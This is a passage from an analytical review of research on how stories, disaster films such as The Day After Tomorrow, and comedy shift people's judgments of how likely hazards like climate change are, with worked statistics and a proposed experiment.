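This comes close to the fair test of entertainment framing, since every reader received the same words. It counts against the idea that people automatically discount whatever they know to be fiction. People may still discount fiction slightly, though. The largest experiment had about 90 readers per label, so it could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

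The story was also realistic, and in fact true. Readers who are told it is fiction can conclude that this girl did not die in this mall, but not that malls are safe, and they may reasonably assume that a writer of realistic stories knows roughly what the world is like. They might treat a film about an alien invasion differently. Whether readers discount a story may depend more on how far-fetched it seems than on whether it is labeled fiction.

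### False claims and the sleeper effect

Some researchers have tested more directly whether people pick up falsehoods from fiction. Gerrig and Deborah Prentice wrote a story called "The Kidnapping", in which the characters make claims about the world in passing. Half of these claims are false, such as that most forms of mental illness are contagious. *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) reviews the experiments that followed, in which readers' beliefs moved towards the false claims. In one, by Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997), readers were less persuaded when the story took place at their own university, perhaps because a familiar setting made them more careful. Later experimenters did not find this difference, so the evidence is too weak to conclude that audiences are more gullible about unfamiliar places or distant futures.

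Appel and Richter asked how such beliefs change over time. The beliefs can grow stronger through the sleeper effect, which requires that people remember a message after they have forgotten their reason to distrust it.

A hypothetical reader puts the chance of a severe pandemic in the next decade at 10%, then reads a thriller in which a scientist argues that one is coming. The argument alone would add 8 percentage points to her estimate, but she takes off 6 because it comes from a thriller, which leaves her at 12%. A month later, she remembers less of the argument, so it adds only 5 points. But she has almost forgotten where she read it, so she takes off only 1, which puts her at 14%. Her estimate has risen although she has learned nothing more about pandemics. If her memory of the argument had faded as fast as her memory of its source, her estimate would have drifted back towards 10%.

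People can forget which information came from a story. Appel and Richter cite a 2003 study by Marsh, Meade and Roediger in which people could usually identify this information soon after reading, but were less accurate a week later.

In Appel and Richter's own experiment, 58 people in Cologne read a 19-page version of "The Kidnapping" with eight true and eight false claims, and 23 read an unrelated story. Half of them rated their agreement with the claims on a nine-point scale immediately afterwards, and the other half did so two weeks later. People who had read a false claim agreed less with the truth than those who had read the unrelated story, by 0.34 points immediately and 0.61 points after two weeks. True claims made no significant difference at either time, presumably because most people already believed them.

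Appel and Richter describe this as a marked sleeper effect, but the evidence that the false beliefs strengthened over the two weeks is thin, and much weaker than the evidence that they lasted. Different people answered at the two times, so the study didn't track change in any one person's belief. The increase for false claims, from 0.34 to 0.61, is only about one and a half times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The significant result was for the gap between true and false claims, which widened partly because agreement with the true ones rose slightly.

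The explanation is also uncertain, because Appel and Richter did not test whether readers discounted the story at first or later forgot that it was fiction. If a fiction label makes no difference to what people believe, as Green and Brock found, readers may not discount the story at first. A sleeper effect seems more likely when viewers leave a film thinking its science is absurd, provided they remember the disaster for longer than they remember their objections to the science.

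### Pooled effects, and what they measure

Single experiments with students provide little evidence of how much stories persuade in general. *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (2025) reviews 17 meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of earlier ones. A newer meta-analysis, *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), is the largest on film, television and radio. It pooled 77 randomised comparisons with 24,380 participants. The average standardised effect was 0.24 in the 63 that compared a story with an unrelated message or no message. This effect was almost the same for programmes made to entertain as for those made to educate.

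In *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, Oschatz and Marker (2020) asked whether a story persuades better than a non-narrative message, a question that matters more for framing. They pooled 14 studies, nearly all about health.

| Outcome | Story compared with no relevant message (Rahmani and colleagues) | Story compared with non-narrative message, measured at once (Oschatz and Marker) |
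|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Stories clearly change beliefs when compared with no message. Compared with a leaflet or a lecture, they have a small advantage in changing attitudes and intentions and almost none in changing beliefs (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17). Rahmani and colleagues also found no significant difference between stories and equivalent non-narrative messages, though they had only 14 comparisons and their estimates were very imprecise.

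A probability judgment is a belief, so the middle row is the relevant one, but neither meta-analysis has a separate category for probabilities. Of the 51 immediate comparisons that Oschatz and Marker pooled, 26 concerned attitudes, 16 beliefs, 8 intentions and one a mixture of attitudes and beliefs. Any probability judgments would be among the 16, together with other beliefs. Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues, in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions*, analysed knowledge, intentions, attitudes, behaviour and people's confidence in their own abilities.

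Other meta-analyses compare stories with statistics. Xu (2022) pooled 65 comparisons with 13,113 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* reports that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. Its finding that stories have no advantage in changing beliefs matches Oschatz and Marker's, but its finding on attitudes does not.

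*Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) is an apparent exception. It found that narrative evidence raised perceived environmental risk, particularly in videos. But perceived risk is usually defined to include severity as well as probability (*The narrative bias revisited*), so the videos may have raised only judgments of severity.

Across studies, Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 when researchers measured it immediately and 0.20 when they waited more than a day. The difference was not significant, but the two averages came from different sets of studies. In almost all the studies that measured the same effect both early and late, it declined. Oschatz and Marker found that the advantage of stories over other messages persisted for up to six months without growing. So some persistence is common, but effects that grow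 over time, called sleeper effects, seem to be the exception.

Absorption explains little of that advantage. Oschatz and Marker estimated that the part that ran through absorption was about 0.01, compared with 0.13 for the rest. The estimate is rough because few studies had measured absorption, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that absorption is the main reason stories persuade.

Effects may also be weaker outside the laboratory. The average effect was 0.32 in laboratory experiments and 0.11 in field experiments, and the field average is too uncertain to exclude zero. Someone half-watching a disaster film at home could well be less affected than a student watching it for an experiment.

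### An insurance drama and opinion on health care

Most of these experiments used short stories or purpose-made programmes. In *Moving Pictures?*, Adkins and Castle (2013) instead randomly assigned 268 American students to watch one of three Hollywood films. In *The Rainmaker*, an insurance company refuses to pay for the transplant that a young man with leukaemia needs. *As Good as It Gets* is a romance that touches on a sick boy's medical care. *That Thing You Do!*, about a pop group, served as the control. The students thought the study was about film ratings. They answered four questions about health-care policy two weeks before the film, immediately afterwards and two weeks later, when 252 of them remained in the study.

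Among viewers of *The Rainmaker*, support for a new agency to oversee insurers rose from 3.09 to 3.52 on a five-point scale and was still 3.39 two weeks later. In the control group, it stayed at 3.22 and then fell to 3.14. Relative to the control group, the film's effect was about 0.4 standard deviations at first and 0.3 after two weeks. Its viewers also became more supportive of expanding public insurance for the uninsured and creating an optional government insurance scheme, though less consistently. Their views on "government run healthcare" did not change.

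Random assignment rules out self-selection, and the control group was exposed to the same news that month. Across the two films, four questions and two follow-ups, 5 of 16 comparisons with the control group were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance. A popular film can evidently shift some opinions for at least two weeks.

Adkins and Castle expected opinions to change most on the insurance agency, because politicians and the press had debated it least and students would have few settled views about it. If they were right about the reason, films may have more influence on opinions about hazards that people seldom discuss. But the agency is also the policy closest to the plot, which is about a dishonest insurer, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

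We also can't tell from Adkins and Castle's study whether viewers came to think that insurers cheat more often. Support for a policy depends on how likely people think a problem is, but also on how bad they think it is, who they think deserves help and whether they trust the government to provide it. A student might leave *The Rainmaker* furious at the company and in favour of the agency, while still believing that insurers wrongly refuse 5 claims in every 100. Another might raise that estimate to 20 but oppose the agency because he expects the insurers to end up controlling it. To find out whether the film changed the students' probability judgments, Adkins and Castle would have had to ask them for their estimates.

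## When a disaster film lowers perceived probability: The Day After Tomorrow

Researchers who studied *The Day After Tomorrow* did ask viewers for probability judgments. In Germany and England, viewers gave lower answers after the film than before it, although the availability heuristic predicts the opposite. In the United States, people who had seen the film gave higher answers to a similar question than people who had not.

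The film's hero, Jack Hall, studies past climates for a US government agency. At a conference in New Delhi, he warns that global warming could shut down the ocean currents that carry heat across the North Atlantic, but the US vice president dismisses him. The currents fail within weeks. Hailstones the size of grapefruit hit Tokyo, tornadoes wreck central Los Angeles and a wave floods Manhattan. Giant storms then freeze much of the northern hemisphere, and Hall sets out through the snow to rescue his son in New York.

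Some of this had scientific support. Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), in *Double Impact*, compared the film's claims with the science of the time:

| Claim in the film | Assessment in 2004 |
|---|---|
| Humans are changing the climate | True |
| Warming will melt the polar ice caps | True |
| Warming will bring more extreme weather | True or very probable |
| Warming might shut down the North Atlantic circulation | Contested, but possible |
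| Warming will cause a new ice age in the northern hemisphere | Very improbable or false |
| Storm surges will resemble tsunamis | False |
| Temperatures in giant storms will suddenly drop by 150°F (83°C) | False |

Scientists disagreed about how this mixture would affect audiences. *Cinematic Arguments* (2006), an essay on their public comments, quotes the climate expert Tom Prugh, who found "a kernel of truth" in the film and urged people to see it. He said abrupt climate change had happened a couple of times in the past 13,000 years, but never in a few days. Janet Sawin of the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, reported a fear that viewers would decide such things "could never happen" and stop worrying. She also thought the film could make sceptics more sceptical.

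### German viewers become less certain

Reusswig and colleagues questioned cinema audiences in six German cities in June and early July 2004. They matched the answers 1,118 people gave before the film with the answers the same people gave afterwards. In one question, they asked how probable a change in the global climate was, without specifying a date or a kind of change. The four possible answers were in words because the researchers thought percentages would give a false impression of precision.

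They expected the film to make climate change seem more probable. Instead, the share of viewers who called it "very probable" fell from 41.8% to 25.7%, while the share who called it "rather probable" rose from 49.2% to 62.9%. The individual answers show who moved:

| Answer before the film | Very probable after | Rather probable after | Rather improbable after | Very improbable after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
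| Very probable | 214 | 230 | 16 | 1 | 461 |
| Rather probable | 63 | 419 | 57 | 4 | 543 |
| Rather improbable | 3 | 43 | 39 | 2 | 87 |
| Very improbable | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 283 | 694 | 117 | 9 | 1,103 |

The 674 people on the diagonal gave the same answer twice. The 310 to the right of it moved to a less probable answer, and the 119 to the left moved to a more probable one. Most of those who moved down (230) went only from "very" to "rather" probable. The share who thought climate change improbable rose from 9.0% to 11.4%, so viewers mainly lost some confidence and seldom changed sides.

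When the answers are scored from 4 for "very probable" to 1 for "very improbable", the average fell from 3.32 before the film to 3.13 after it. The standard deviation before the film was 0.66, so the standardised effect is about −0.28. This calculation assumes the four answers are evenly spaced, which they may not be.

People often change their answer when asked the same question twice, even if nothing has happened in between. These random changes should go up about as often as down, so among 429 people who changed their answers, a split as uneven as 310 to 119 would almost never occur by chance.

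The results don't support Sawin's worry about sceptics. Of the 99 people who began by calling climate change improbable, 56 later rated it more probable and only 2 rated it less probable. This doesn't show that the film persuaded the 56, because people who start near the bottom of a scale have more room to move up, and some had probably ticked a box carelessly the first time.

Reusswig and colleagues had neither the time nor the money for a control group, so something other than the film's content could have caused the fall. The share who called climate change "extremely dangerous" rose from 22.4% to 32.4% for Germany and barely moved for humanity as a whole, from 56.1% to 56.5%. These results count against one alternative explanation, that people avoid the strongest answer once they have had two hours to think about a subject.

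The rise for Germany resembles the earlier case of the woman who came to expect a worse flood but thought it less likely. People can give higher answers to "How dangerous is it?" because they think the danger is more probable or because they expect it to do more harm. These viewers had become less sure that climate change would happen, so they probably gave higher answers because they imagined worse consequences.

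The researchers also checked whether the effect lasted. Of the 1,118 viewers, 234 left a telephone number. About four weeks later, the researchers reached 149 people and could match 101 of them to their earlier answers. Among the 99 who answered the probability question all three times, 48 said "very probable" before the film, 30 straight after it and 33 on the telephone. The number who thought climate change improbable was 7 both before and straight after the film, and 12 on the telephone.

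Between the cinema and the phone call, 24 of these 99 people raised their ratings and 24 lowered them, so the group showed no clear recovery of the kind a sleeper effect might produce. However, the group was too small to rule out a moderate recovery. Its members were also volunteers who had started out more certain than the full sample, and they answered by telephone instead of on paper.

### More worried in Norwich, but no more convinced

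Lowe and colleagues found a smaller fall among their 301 viewers in Norwich. The standardised effects given earlier were +0.21 for concern and −0.13 for the judged likelihood of experiencing climate change within one's lifetime. Another common method divides each average change by the spread of the individual changes instead of the spread of the first answers. It can be worked out from the published test statistics:

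concern: 4.018 / √301 ≈ 0.23

lifetime likelihood: −2.580 / √301 ≈ −0.15

Both effects are small. Concern rose on average, but 61% of viewers gave the same rating as before, 26% gave a higher one and 12% a lower one.

Viewers also became more concerned about radioactive waste and the loss of species, though neither is part of the film's plot. Their concern about terrorism, AIDS, poverty and genetic modification did not change significantly. The film apparently left people uneasy about environmental damage in general, and that unease can grow without changing how likely they think climate change is.

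Viewers gave sudden climate change "as portrayed in the movie" an average rating of 4.34 on the scale from "absolutely impossible" (1) to "absolutely certain" (8). That is close to the middle, and only about one point below their rating for experiencing climate change in their lifetime. It is a high rating for a scenario whose speed scientists considered impossible, so if viewers discounted the film, they did so only in part.

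A month later, the researchers held discussion groups with eleven of the viewers and asked them to separate the film's facts from its fiction. Most were sure its events would never happen, and one asked how anyone could freeze the world in a day. But they found it hard to say which parts had a scientific basis. One complained of not knowing "where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and thought the film would have had a stronger impact if this had been clear. Another suggested that the same story from the BBC, with a narrator from the north of England, would have made people wonder how serious the danger was.

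These participants knew the film was fiction, but they couldn't tell from that alone which of its claims to believe. A viewer who can't tell the accepted claims from the invented ones might believe too much of the film or too little. Unlike the realistic murder story in Green and Brock's experiments, this film also had a timescale that gave viewers an obvious reason for doubt.

After seeing the horror film *28 Days Later*, one participant spent about a month wondering how to survive if the whole country turned into zombies, and felt that *The Day After Tomorrow* had done nothing more than any film does. Eleven volunteers are too few to show how common such reactions are, but this one shows that a film can occupy people's thoughts without convincing them of anything, which is why it can change measures of concern without changing probability judgments.

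### Higher answers from American viewers

The American results look more favourable to the film. Leiserowitz's essay *The Day After Tomorrow* describes three national surveys, carried out one week before the film's release, three weeks after and four months after. The original article, *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), covers the first two. For the second survey, Leiserowitz recruited extra viewers to compare with people who had not seen the film.

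Among viewers, 83% said they were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. More than 80% of viewers thought it likely to produce more intense weather events over the next 50 years, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to believe that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or cause a new ice age. The differences remained after Leiserowitz controlled for demographic and political factors, and he concludes that a fictional film can change minds on a large scale.

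The survey compared viewers with non-viewers, so self-selection could explain some or all of the gap. Leiserowitz puts the film's audience at about 10% of the US population. Suppose 73% of Americans were already concerned before the release, and 11% of them saw the film, compared with 6% of everyone else. Out of every 10,000 people, the audience would include 803 who were concerned and 162 who were not. Then 83% of viewers and 72% of non-viewers would be concerned, the same percentages as in the survey, even if the film hadn't changed anyone's mind.

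Controlling for demographic and political factors may not have removed this problem, and there are signs that the audience was unusual. *Climate change à la Hollywood* (2004), a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, reports that American viewers were much more inclined to vote for John Kerry than for George W. Bush in that year's presidential election. It would be surprising if one disaster film had produced a large difference in votes by itself, although Leiserowitz thinks it affected voting intentions, and its vice president is an unflattering figure.

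The comparison could also understate the film's effect. Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart found that traffic to six websites about global warming began to rise ten days before the release. If publicity for the film changed the views of people who didn't see it, comparing them with viewers would miss that part of the effect.

The answers about the Gulf Stream and the ice age are better evidence of the film's influence, because these were its own unusual claims and relatively few people would have believed them beforehand. Viewers probably picked up the idea from the film, though people who follow climate news could have heard it elsewhere. In 2003, the BBC broadcast a programme about the same current.

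### Can all three results be right?

The German figures show how self-selection could produce this disagreement. Before the film, 91% of German viewers called climate change probable, and afterward 88.6% called it very or rather probable. Reusswig and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey from the same year in which 85% of Germans were totally or rather convinced that the predicted climate change would happen. A researcher who compared only the 88.6% with the 85% might wrongly conclude that the film had made people more convinced.

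The two German questions had different wording, so a gap of under four points may mean little. The result also depends on which answers we count. Only 25.7% of viewers chose the strongest answer after the film, compared with 34% in the national survey. But a film can make its audience less convinced and still leave it more convinced than the public, if the audience was more convinced to begin with, as may have happened with American viewers.

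Self-selection is a weaker objection to the German and English results, because those studies surveyed the same people before and after the film. Judged probability fell in both audiences, even though 36% of the German viewers but only 5% of those in Norwich gave interest in the climate as a reason for coming.

The three teams also asked different questions. The Germans asked about "climate change" in general, without a date. The Norwich team asked whether people would experience it in their lifetimes. Leiserowitz asked about particular consequences, such as more intense weather within 50 years. A film could easily make a consequence it shows seem more likely while making people less sure about climate change in general.

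After seeing the film, German viewers were more likely to choose the dangers it depicts. When Reusswig and colleagues asked which consequences of climate change were most dangerous, the share choosing cold spells rose by about 20 percentage points, sea-level rise by 11 and storms by 3. Fewer chose drought, food shortages or pests, which do not appear in the film. These answers concern danger, not probability, but they are what we would expect if viewers relied on the examples that came most easily to mind.

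This can only partly reconcile the results. By the conjunction rule, global warming must be at least as probable as global warming that causes stronger storms. Someone who becomes more confident of the storms but less confident of the warming may therefore contradict themselves, though no team asked the same viewers both questions.

The researchers instead attributed the film's very different effects to national politics and culture, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which reported on an October 2004 meeting where teams from Germany, Britain, the United States and Japan compared their results. Climate change was much less prominent in American public debate than in German debate, so the film could tell Americans something new. In Germany, nine in ten viewers already thought climate change probable, so the film could lower their estimates much more than it could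 raise them.

The German table gives this idea some support. Viewers who began at "very probable" moved down by more than half a step on average. Those who began at "rather probable" hardly moved on average, with 63 going up and 61 going down, while the doubters moved up. In a country with as many doubters as firm believers, these movements would roughly cancel out. However, some of this movement is ordinary variation in people's answers, which shifts those who started at either end of the scale towards the middle without changing the overall average. A different starting point might therefore explain why the film had no effect on Americans' probability judgments, but it does not show that the film raised them.

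The before-and-after studies are better evidence of how the film affected viewers' probability judgments, and both found a decrease. The results for concern are more consistent. Concern rose in Norwich and was higher among American viewers, and Bumpus and Auffray (2024), in *How To Get Cli-Fi To Hit the Mark*, conclude from existing research that climate films generally raise it. Most of that research covers the same few films, though, and the Norwich participants said their concern had faded within a month.

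### Why would a far-fetched film lower the probability?

Discounting alone can't explain the decrease, because a viewer who gives the film no weight should leave the cinema with the same probability judgment as before. Under Bayes' rule, the odds fall only when they are multiplied by a likelihood ratio below 1. The UN's climate panel used "very probable" for 90–99% and "probable" for 66–90%, so a viewer who moved down one step might have gone from 95% to 80%. The odds would fall from 19 to 4, which implies a ratio of 4/19, or about 0.21, as if writers were almost five times as likely to tell the story if climate change were not real. Hardly anyone would defend that view of Hollywood, so either viewers reasoned badly or something else lowered their estimates.

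Reusswig and colleagues suggest that viewers' doubts about the film's events made them more doubtful about climate change itself. Before seeing the film, people expected slow warming, melting ice and damage mostly in distant countries. The film showed them a sudden freeze in rich countries, caused by an ocean current that many had never heard of. Viewers who took this to be climate change may have become less sure that it would happen.

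The researchers call this explanation "highly speculative", but they have some evidence for it. When asked for an example of something they had learned, 19% of the viewers who answered mentioned ocean circulation, 15% cold or an ice age, and 8% the speed of change. The film had changed many viewers' idea of climate change.

Most of the viewers who stopped calling climate change very probable must have thought the film had some truth in it. The fall therefore can't be explained mainly by people dismissing both the film and climate change as fantasy. Only 107 viewers, about 10%, said the film had nothing to do with reality, while 79% thought it exaggerated but had a reliable scientific basis. Of those 107, 18 still said afterwards that climate change was very probable, so at most 89 of the 247 viewers who abandoned that answer had dismissed the film as fiction.

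Viewers did not become generally distrustful of climate warnings, so such distrust is a weaker explanation for the drop in perceived probability. If they had, more of them should have come to think that the media exaggerate the consequences of climate change, but 686 of 1,104 agreed at least partly with that view both before and after the film. The share who wanted to wait for more certain science before acting fell from 25% to 20%.

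Perhaps the film changed what viewers took the question to mean. Before the film, "a change in the global climate" might have suggested two or three degrees of warming, and afterwards a frozen New York. Someone who thinks the warming very probable and the freeze less so could then give a lower probability after the film while remaining just as convinced of global warming.

Some viewers may also have lowered their probability answers because they now thought people could prevent the change, since the question did not say whether governments would act. The share who thought humanity could still hold back climate change, at least partly, rose from 45% to 55%, and 82% took the film's main message to be that people should save the climate to avoid a disaster. Support theory would predict lower probability answers if the film had brought ways of avoiding the disaster to mind. The film shows almost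 none, but 22% of those who gave an example of what they had learned mentioned ways to limit climate change, such as cycling more often or ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of the time.

People can reject a film's events without giving up their view of the real hazard. Griffin (2017), in *Audience Reactions to Climate Change and Science in Disaster Cli-fi Films*, held six small discussion groups with American students, who each watched one of three low-budget films, such as *NYC: Tornado Terror*. The students doubted the speed and severity of the disasters, but many accepted that climate change affects extreme weather and objected only to how the films connected the two. However, Griffin had asked them directly about realism and science, which encouraged them to make that distinction, whereas people filling in a questionnaire in a cinema foyer are not prompted in this way.

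Griffin also describes research suggesting that unrealistic scenes interrupt people's absorption in a story and so make it less persuasive. One student found the film so exaggerated that they "couldn't really get into the characters". The same student called it environmentalist propaganda, and in these groups people who doubted human-caused climate change objected most strongly. They may have found the film absurd because they disliked its message, so we can't tell from these discussions whether implausibility weakened its influence. Being less absorbed could explain why a film fails to raise people's probability judgments, but not why it lowers them.

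### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Repeating the 2006 British experiment, which compared the film with scientific reading, would not separate the effect of drama from that of implausibility, because the film is both more dramatic and less plausible than the reading.

A better experiment would have three groups. The first would watch *The Day After Tomorrow*. The second would watch an equally gripping film in which the climate changes as scientists expect, with heatwaves and floods over several decades. The third would watch a disaster film on an unrelated subject. If only the first group became less certain of climate change, the implausible events would be the likely cause. If the first two groups did, the change could be explained without the implausible events. If all three did, that would suggest an effect of disaster films in general, or of answering the same questions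 twice.

The researchers would also need more precise questions than the German team used. They could ask for percentages and put three questions to everyone: how likely is "climate change", how likely is at least 2°C of warming by 2100, and how likely is that warming if emissions keep rising? The explanations predict different answers from people who have seen *The Day After Tomorrow*:

| Explanation | "Climate change" | 2°C of warming by 2100 | The same warming if emissions keep rising |
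|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the ice age spreads | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| "Climate change" takes on a new meaning | Falls | No change | No change |
| People expect prevention to work | Falls | Falls | No change |

If more than one explanation is true, the answer to the first question should fall the most. The researchers would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between them. They could ask the questions two weeks before the film and again after it, as Adkins and Castle did, so that viewers would be less likely to remember their first answers.

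The experiment could also test the Norwich participant's complaint about not knowing where the truth ended. After watching *The Day After Tomorrow*, half the viewers would read a page separating its accepted claims from its false ones, and the other half would read a page about how the film was made. If doubt spreads because viewers can't tell the two kinds of claim apart, the first page should bring their estimates of future warming back up while lowering their estimates of a sudden ice age.

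## Humour and satire

*The Day After Tomorrow* gave its audience a reason for doubt by showing things that could not happen. Joking about a hazard also gives people a reason for doubt, even if every fact in the joke is true. But comedy reaches people who would never read a report on climate change, and they may not look for objections while they are laughing. Humour could therefore make a hazard seem more or less likely, depending on which effect is stronger.

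### Attention and discounting

Researchers usually attribute humour's influence to attention and liking. Skurka, Eng and Oliver (2022), in *On the Effects and Boundaries of Awe and Humor Appeals*, cite Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne (2007) for the view that humour makes an audience like the speaker more. They add that people probably pay closer attention because they want to get the joke. Both effects give people less reason to argue against the message.

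Listeners may discount what they hear in a joke. In ordinary conversation, saying "I was only joking" withdraws a claim. Someone who hears a joke about a deadly virus may assume that the speaker doesn't stand by the details or isn't really afraid.

Experiments that require people to watch a humorous message can measure how much they discount a joke, but they largely miss humour's advantage in reaching people who would otherwise have ignored the subject. Suppose a health agency wants 1,000 people to know that a pandemic is more likely than they think. If it sends them a leaflet, 300 read it and raise their estimates by 10 percentage points. If it sends a funny video making the same claims, 600 watch it but raise their estimates by only 5 points because it is a joke. The average rise across all 1,000 people is 3 points either way. In a laboratory experiment where everyone has to finish the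 leaflet or the video, the leaflet would raise estimates by 10 points and the video by 5, so humour would seem to halve the effect.

Discounting alone can't push an estimate below where it started, but a joke can also carry its own message. A comedian who mocks people for stockpiling food for a pandemic implies that they are worrying about nothing, while one who mocks people for denying the pandemic implies that the worry is justified. So the effect of humour on probability judgments should depend on the joke's target and whether the audience understands the joke.

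Skurka and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Walter and colleagues (2018), which found that humour had small effects on attitudes and intentions and none on behaviour. Parody was the only style of humour that shifted attitudes and intentions. None of these outcomes is a probability judgment.

### Climate videos with and without jokes

Skurka, Niederdeppe and colleagues compared humour with fear in *Pathways of influence in emotional appeals* (2018). They randomly assigned a large sample of young adults to watch a frightening, humorous or informational video about climate change, or a control video. People who saw the frightening or humorous video were more willing to take part in climate activism than the control group, but only the frightening video directly raised perceived risk.

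This would fit the idea that humour gets people interested while discounting keeps them from taking the danger more seriously. But Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, and neither the frightening nor the humorous video had the overall effects found in 2018. Their preregistered study used the same videos and questions and a similar sample. One explanation they consider is that climate change is a fast-moving public issue, so a video's audience may be different a few years later.

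The effect of humour on perceived risk did depend on age in both studies. In the replication, the humorous video raised perceived risk only among participants aged 18 to 21. An age difference in two separate samples is harder to dismiss than one in a single sample, since researchers who divide a sample into enough groups will usually find an effect in one of them by chance. It also suggests that results from students may not apply to everyone else.

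The 2022 experiment on awe and humour used a broader sample of 1,507 American adults, with an average age of 44. Each participant watched a video just over a minute long. Some saw waterfalls, mountains and night skies set to uplifting music meant to inspire awe. Others saw the same footage with a comic narrator, either a quirky documentary presenter or a parody of the rapper Snoop Dogg's nature commentaries. The control group watched travel tips or film of household objects being made. Both kinds of nature video ended with a call to reduce air pollution or climate change, and the comic ones added that Earth is hilarious and should stay that way.

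The table gives the differences from the control group in standard deviations. These are approximate because the conversion from the published regression results assumes that the three groups were equal in size.

| Outcome | Judgment it comes closest to | Comic narration | Uplifting music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that climate change is happening | Probability | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Risk it poses, assuming it is happening | Severity | 0.15 | 0.23 |
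| Support for low-carbon policies | Engagement | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Intention to take part in activism | Engagement | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Intention to change one's own habits | Engagement | 0.04 | 0.23 |

For the comic videos, only the first two differences were statistically significant, the first barely so. This is roughly the reverse of the 2018 result, in which humour raised intentions but not perceived risk. The two experiments don't form a consistent pattern unless parody works quite differently from the humour in the earlier video.

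The comparison between the two nature videos is more informative because they used the same pictures and closing message. The video with jokes did no better than the one with music on any outcome, and it did worse on policy support and both kinds of intention. We can't tell whether the jokes weakened the message or the music strengthened it, since no group saw the footage with a plain narrator.

Viewers of the humorous videos rated their amusement at 4.10 on a seven-point scale, only slightly above the 3.69 given by people who had watched travel tips or factory footage. Funnier videos might have had larger effects, in either direction.

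The risk question asked people to assume that climate change is happening and then say how much risk it poses to human health, safety or prosperity. Because of that assumption, the answers mainly concern severity, although they can also reflect how likely people think the various harms are. The researchers did not ask this question of people who had said that climate change was definitely not happening, and instead gave them the lowest risk score. If a joke moved someone from "definitely not" to "probably not", his risk score could therefore rise from 1 to 5 even though he had always thought that climate change would be fairly dangerous if it were real.

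Intentions to prepare are an even less direct measure of how likely people think a disaster is. The US Centers for Disease Control's zombie preparedness campaign used an imaginary disaster to interest people in preparing for real ones. A woman might pack water and a torch because the campaign made a dull chore fun, while still putting the chance of a hurricane at 5%. Another might decide that hurricanes are more likely than she had thought but never get round to packing anything. Researchers testing such a campaign would have to ask people how likely they think a real emergency is, because intentions to prepare could rise without any change in that judgment.

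### When the audience misreads the joke

Irony is easier to misunderstand than a nature parody because listeners must work out that the speaker means the opposite of what he says. Brewer and McKnight (2015), in *Climate as Comedy*, compared irony with more direct satire using clips from two American television programmes. In *The Daily Show*, Jon Stewart mocked the news in his own voice, with sarcasm and exaggerated expressions. In *The Colbert Report*, Stephen Colbert played a conservative talk-show host and always stayed in character.

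Both clips covered the same story. A physicist who had been sceptical about global warming re-examined the temperature data, partly with money from the oil billionaires Charles and David Koch, and concluded that the warming was real. Brewer and McKnight randomly assigned 424 people, nearly all aged 18 to 24, to watch one of these clips or part of a programme about the search for Bigfoot. Participants then rated how sure they were about global warming, from 1 (extremely sure it is not happening) to 9 (extremely sure it is).

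Average certainty that the planet is warming was 6.32 after the Bigfoot clip, 6.91 after Stewart and 6.83 after Colbert. Brewer and McKnight put the standardised effects at 0.30 for Stewart and 0.26 for Colbert. This scale is closer to a probability judgment than most measures in research on humour, since it measures how confident people are that something is true. However, it concerns a present fact and not a future catastrophe, and a person can be certain that the planet is warming and still expect little harm from it.

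The result shows that satire doesn't stop people from learning, but it doesn't show that satire helps, because nobody watched an ordinary news report of the same story. The story was good evidence for global warming. Suppose a viewer starts out thinking there is a 60% chance that global warming is real. If she thinks this physicist would confirm it with a probability of 80% if it were real and 10% if it were not, then by Bayes' rule she should multiply her odds by 8, which raises her estimate to about 92%. The observed rise of half a point on a nine-point scale is small by comparison. Many participants may have already heard the story or been fairly sure to begin with, but the news could easily have produced the increase without the jokes.

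Participants also said what they thought the host believed. Among those who saw Stewart, 67% said he believed global warming was happening, compared with 52% for Colbert. The answers for Colbert varied with viewers' politics:

| Viewers' politics | Colbert believes it is happening | Unclear what he believes | Colbert believes it is not happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Moderate | 40% | 47% | 13% |
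| Conservative | 41% | 38% | 22% |

Brewer and McKnight interpret this as biased processing, in which viewers read Colbert's ambiguous message in line with their own politics. That may be part of the explanation, but moderates recognised his real view no more often than conservatives did, so liberals are the group that stands out. Both programmes had disproportionately liberal audiences, and some liberals may already have known that Colbert was playing a character. The irony also left more people unsure of his view than it misled. Stewart's meaning was plain, yet 10% of viewers thought he believed global warming was not happening, so some of the 16% who thought the same of Colbert were probably inattentive.

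People who recognised that the host accepted global warming were more certain of it themselves. With Colbert, their certainty averaged 7.40, compared with 6.07 among those who thought he rejected it. People who were already sure about global warming may have assumed that the host agreed with them, so this difference doesn't prove that misreading the joke reduced its effect.

Colbert's clip worked about as well on average as Stewart's, even though it caused more confusion. This is probably because the irony did not hide the news. A viewer who took Colbert for a real conservative still heard him report, with apparent shock, that a sceptic had changed his mind. Irony should mislead viewers more when the false claim is the whole joke. If a comedian in character says only that an asteroid could never hit the Earth, a viewer who misses the irony hears only reassurance.

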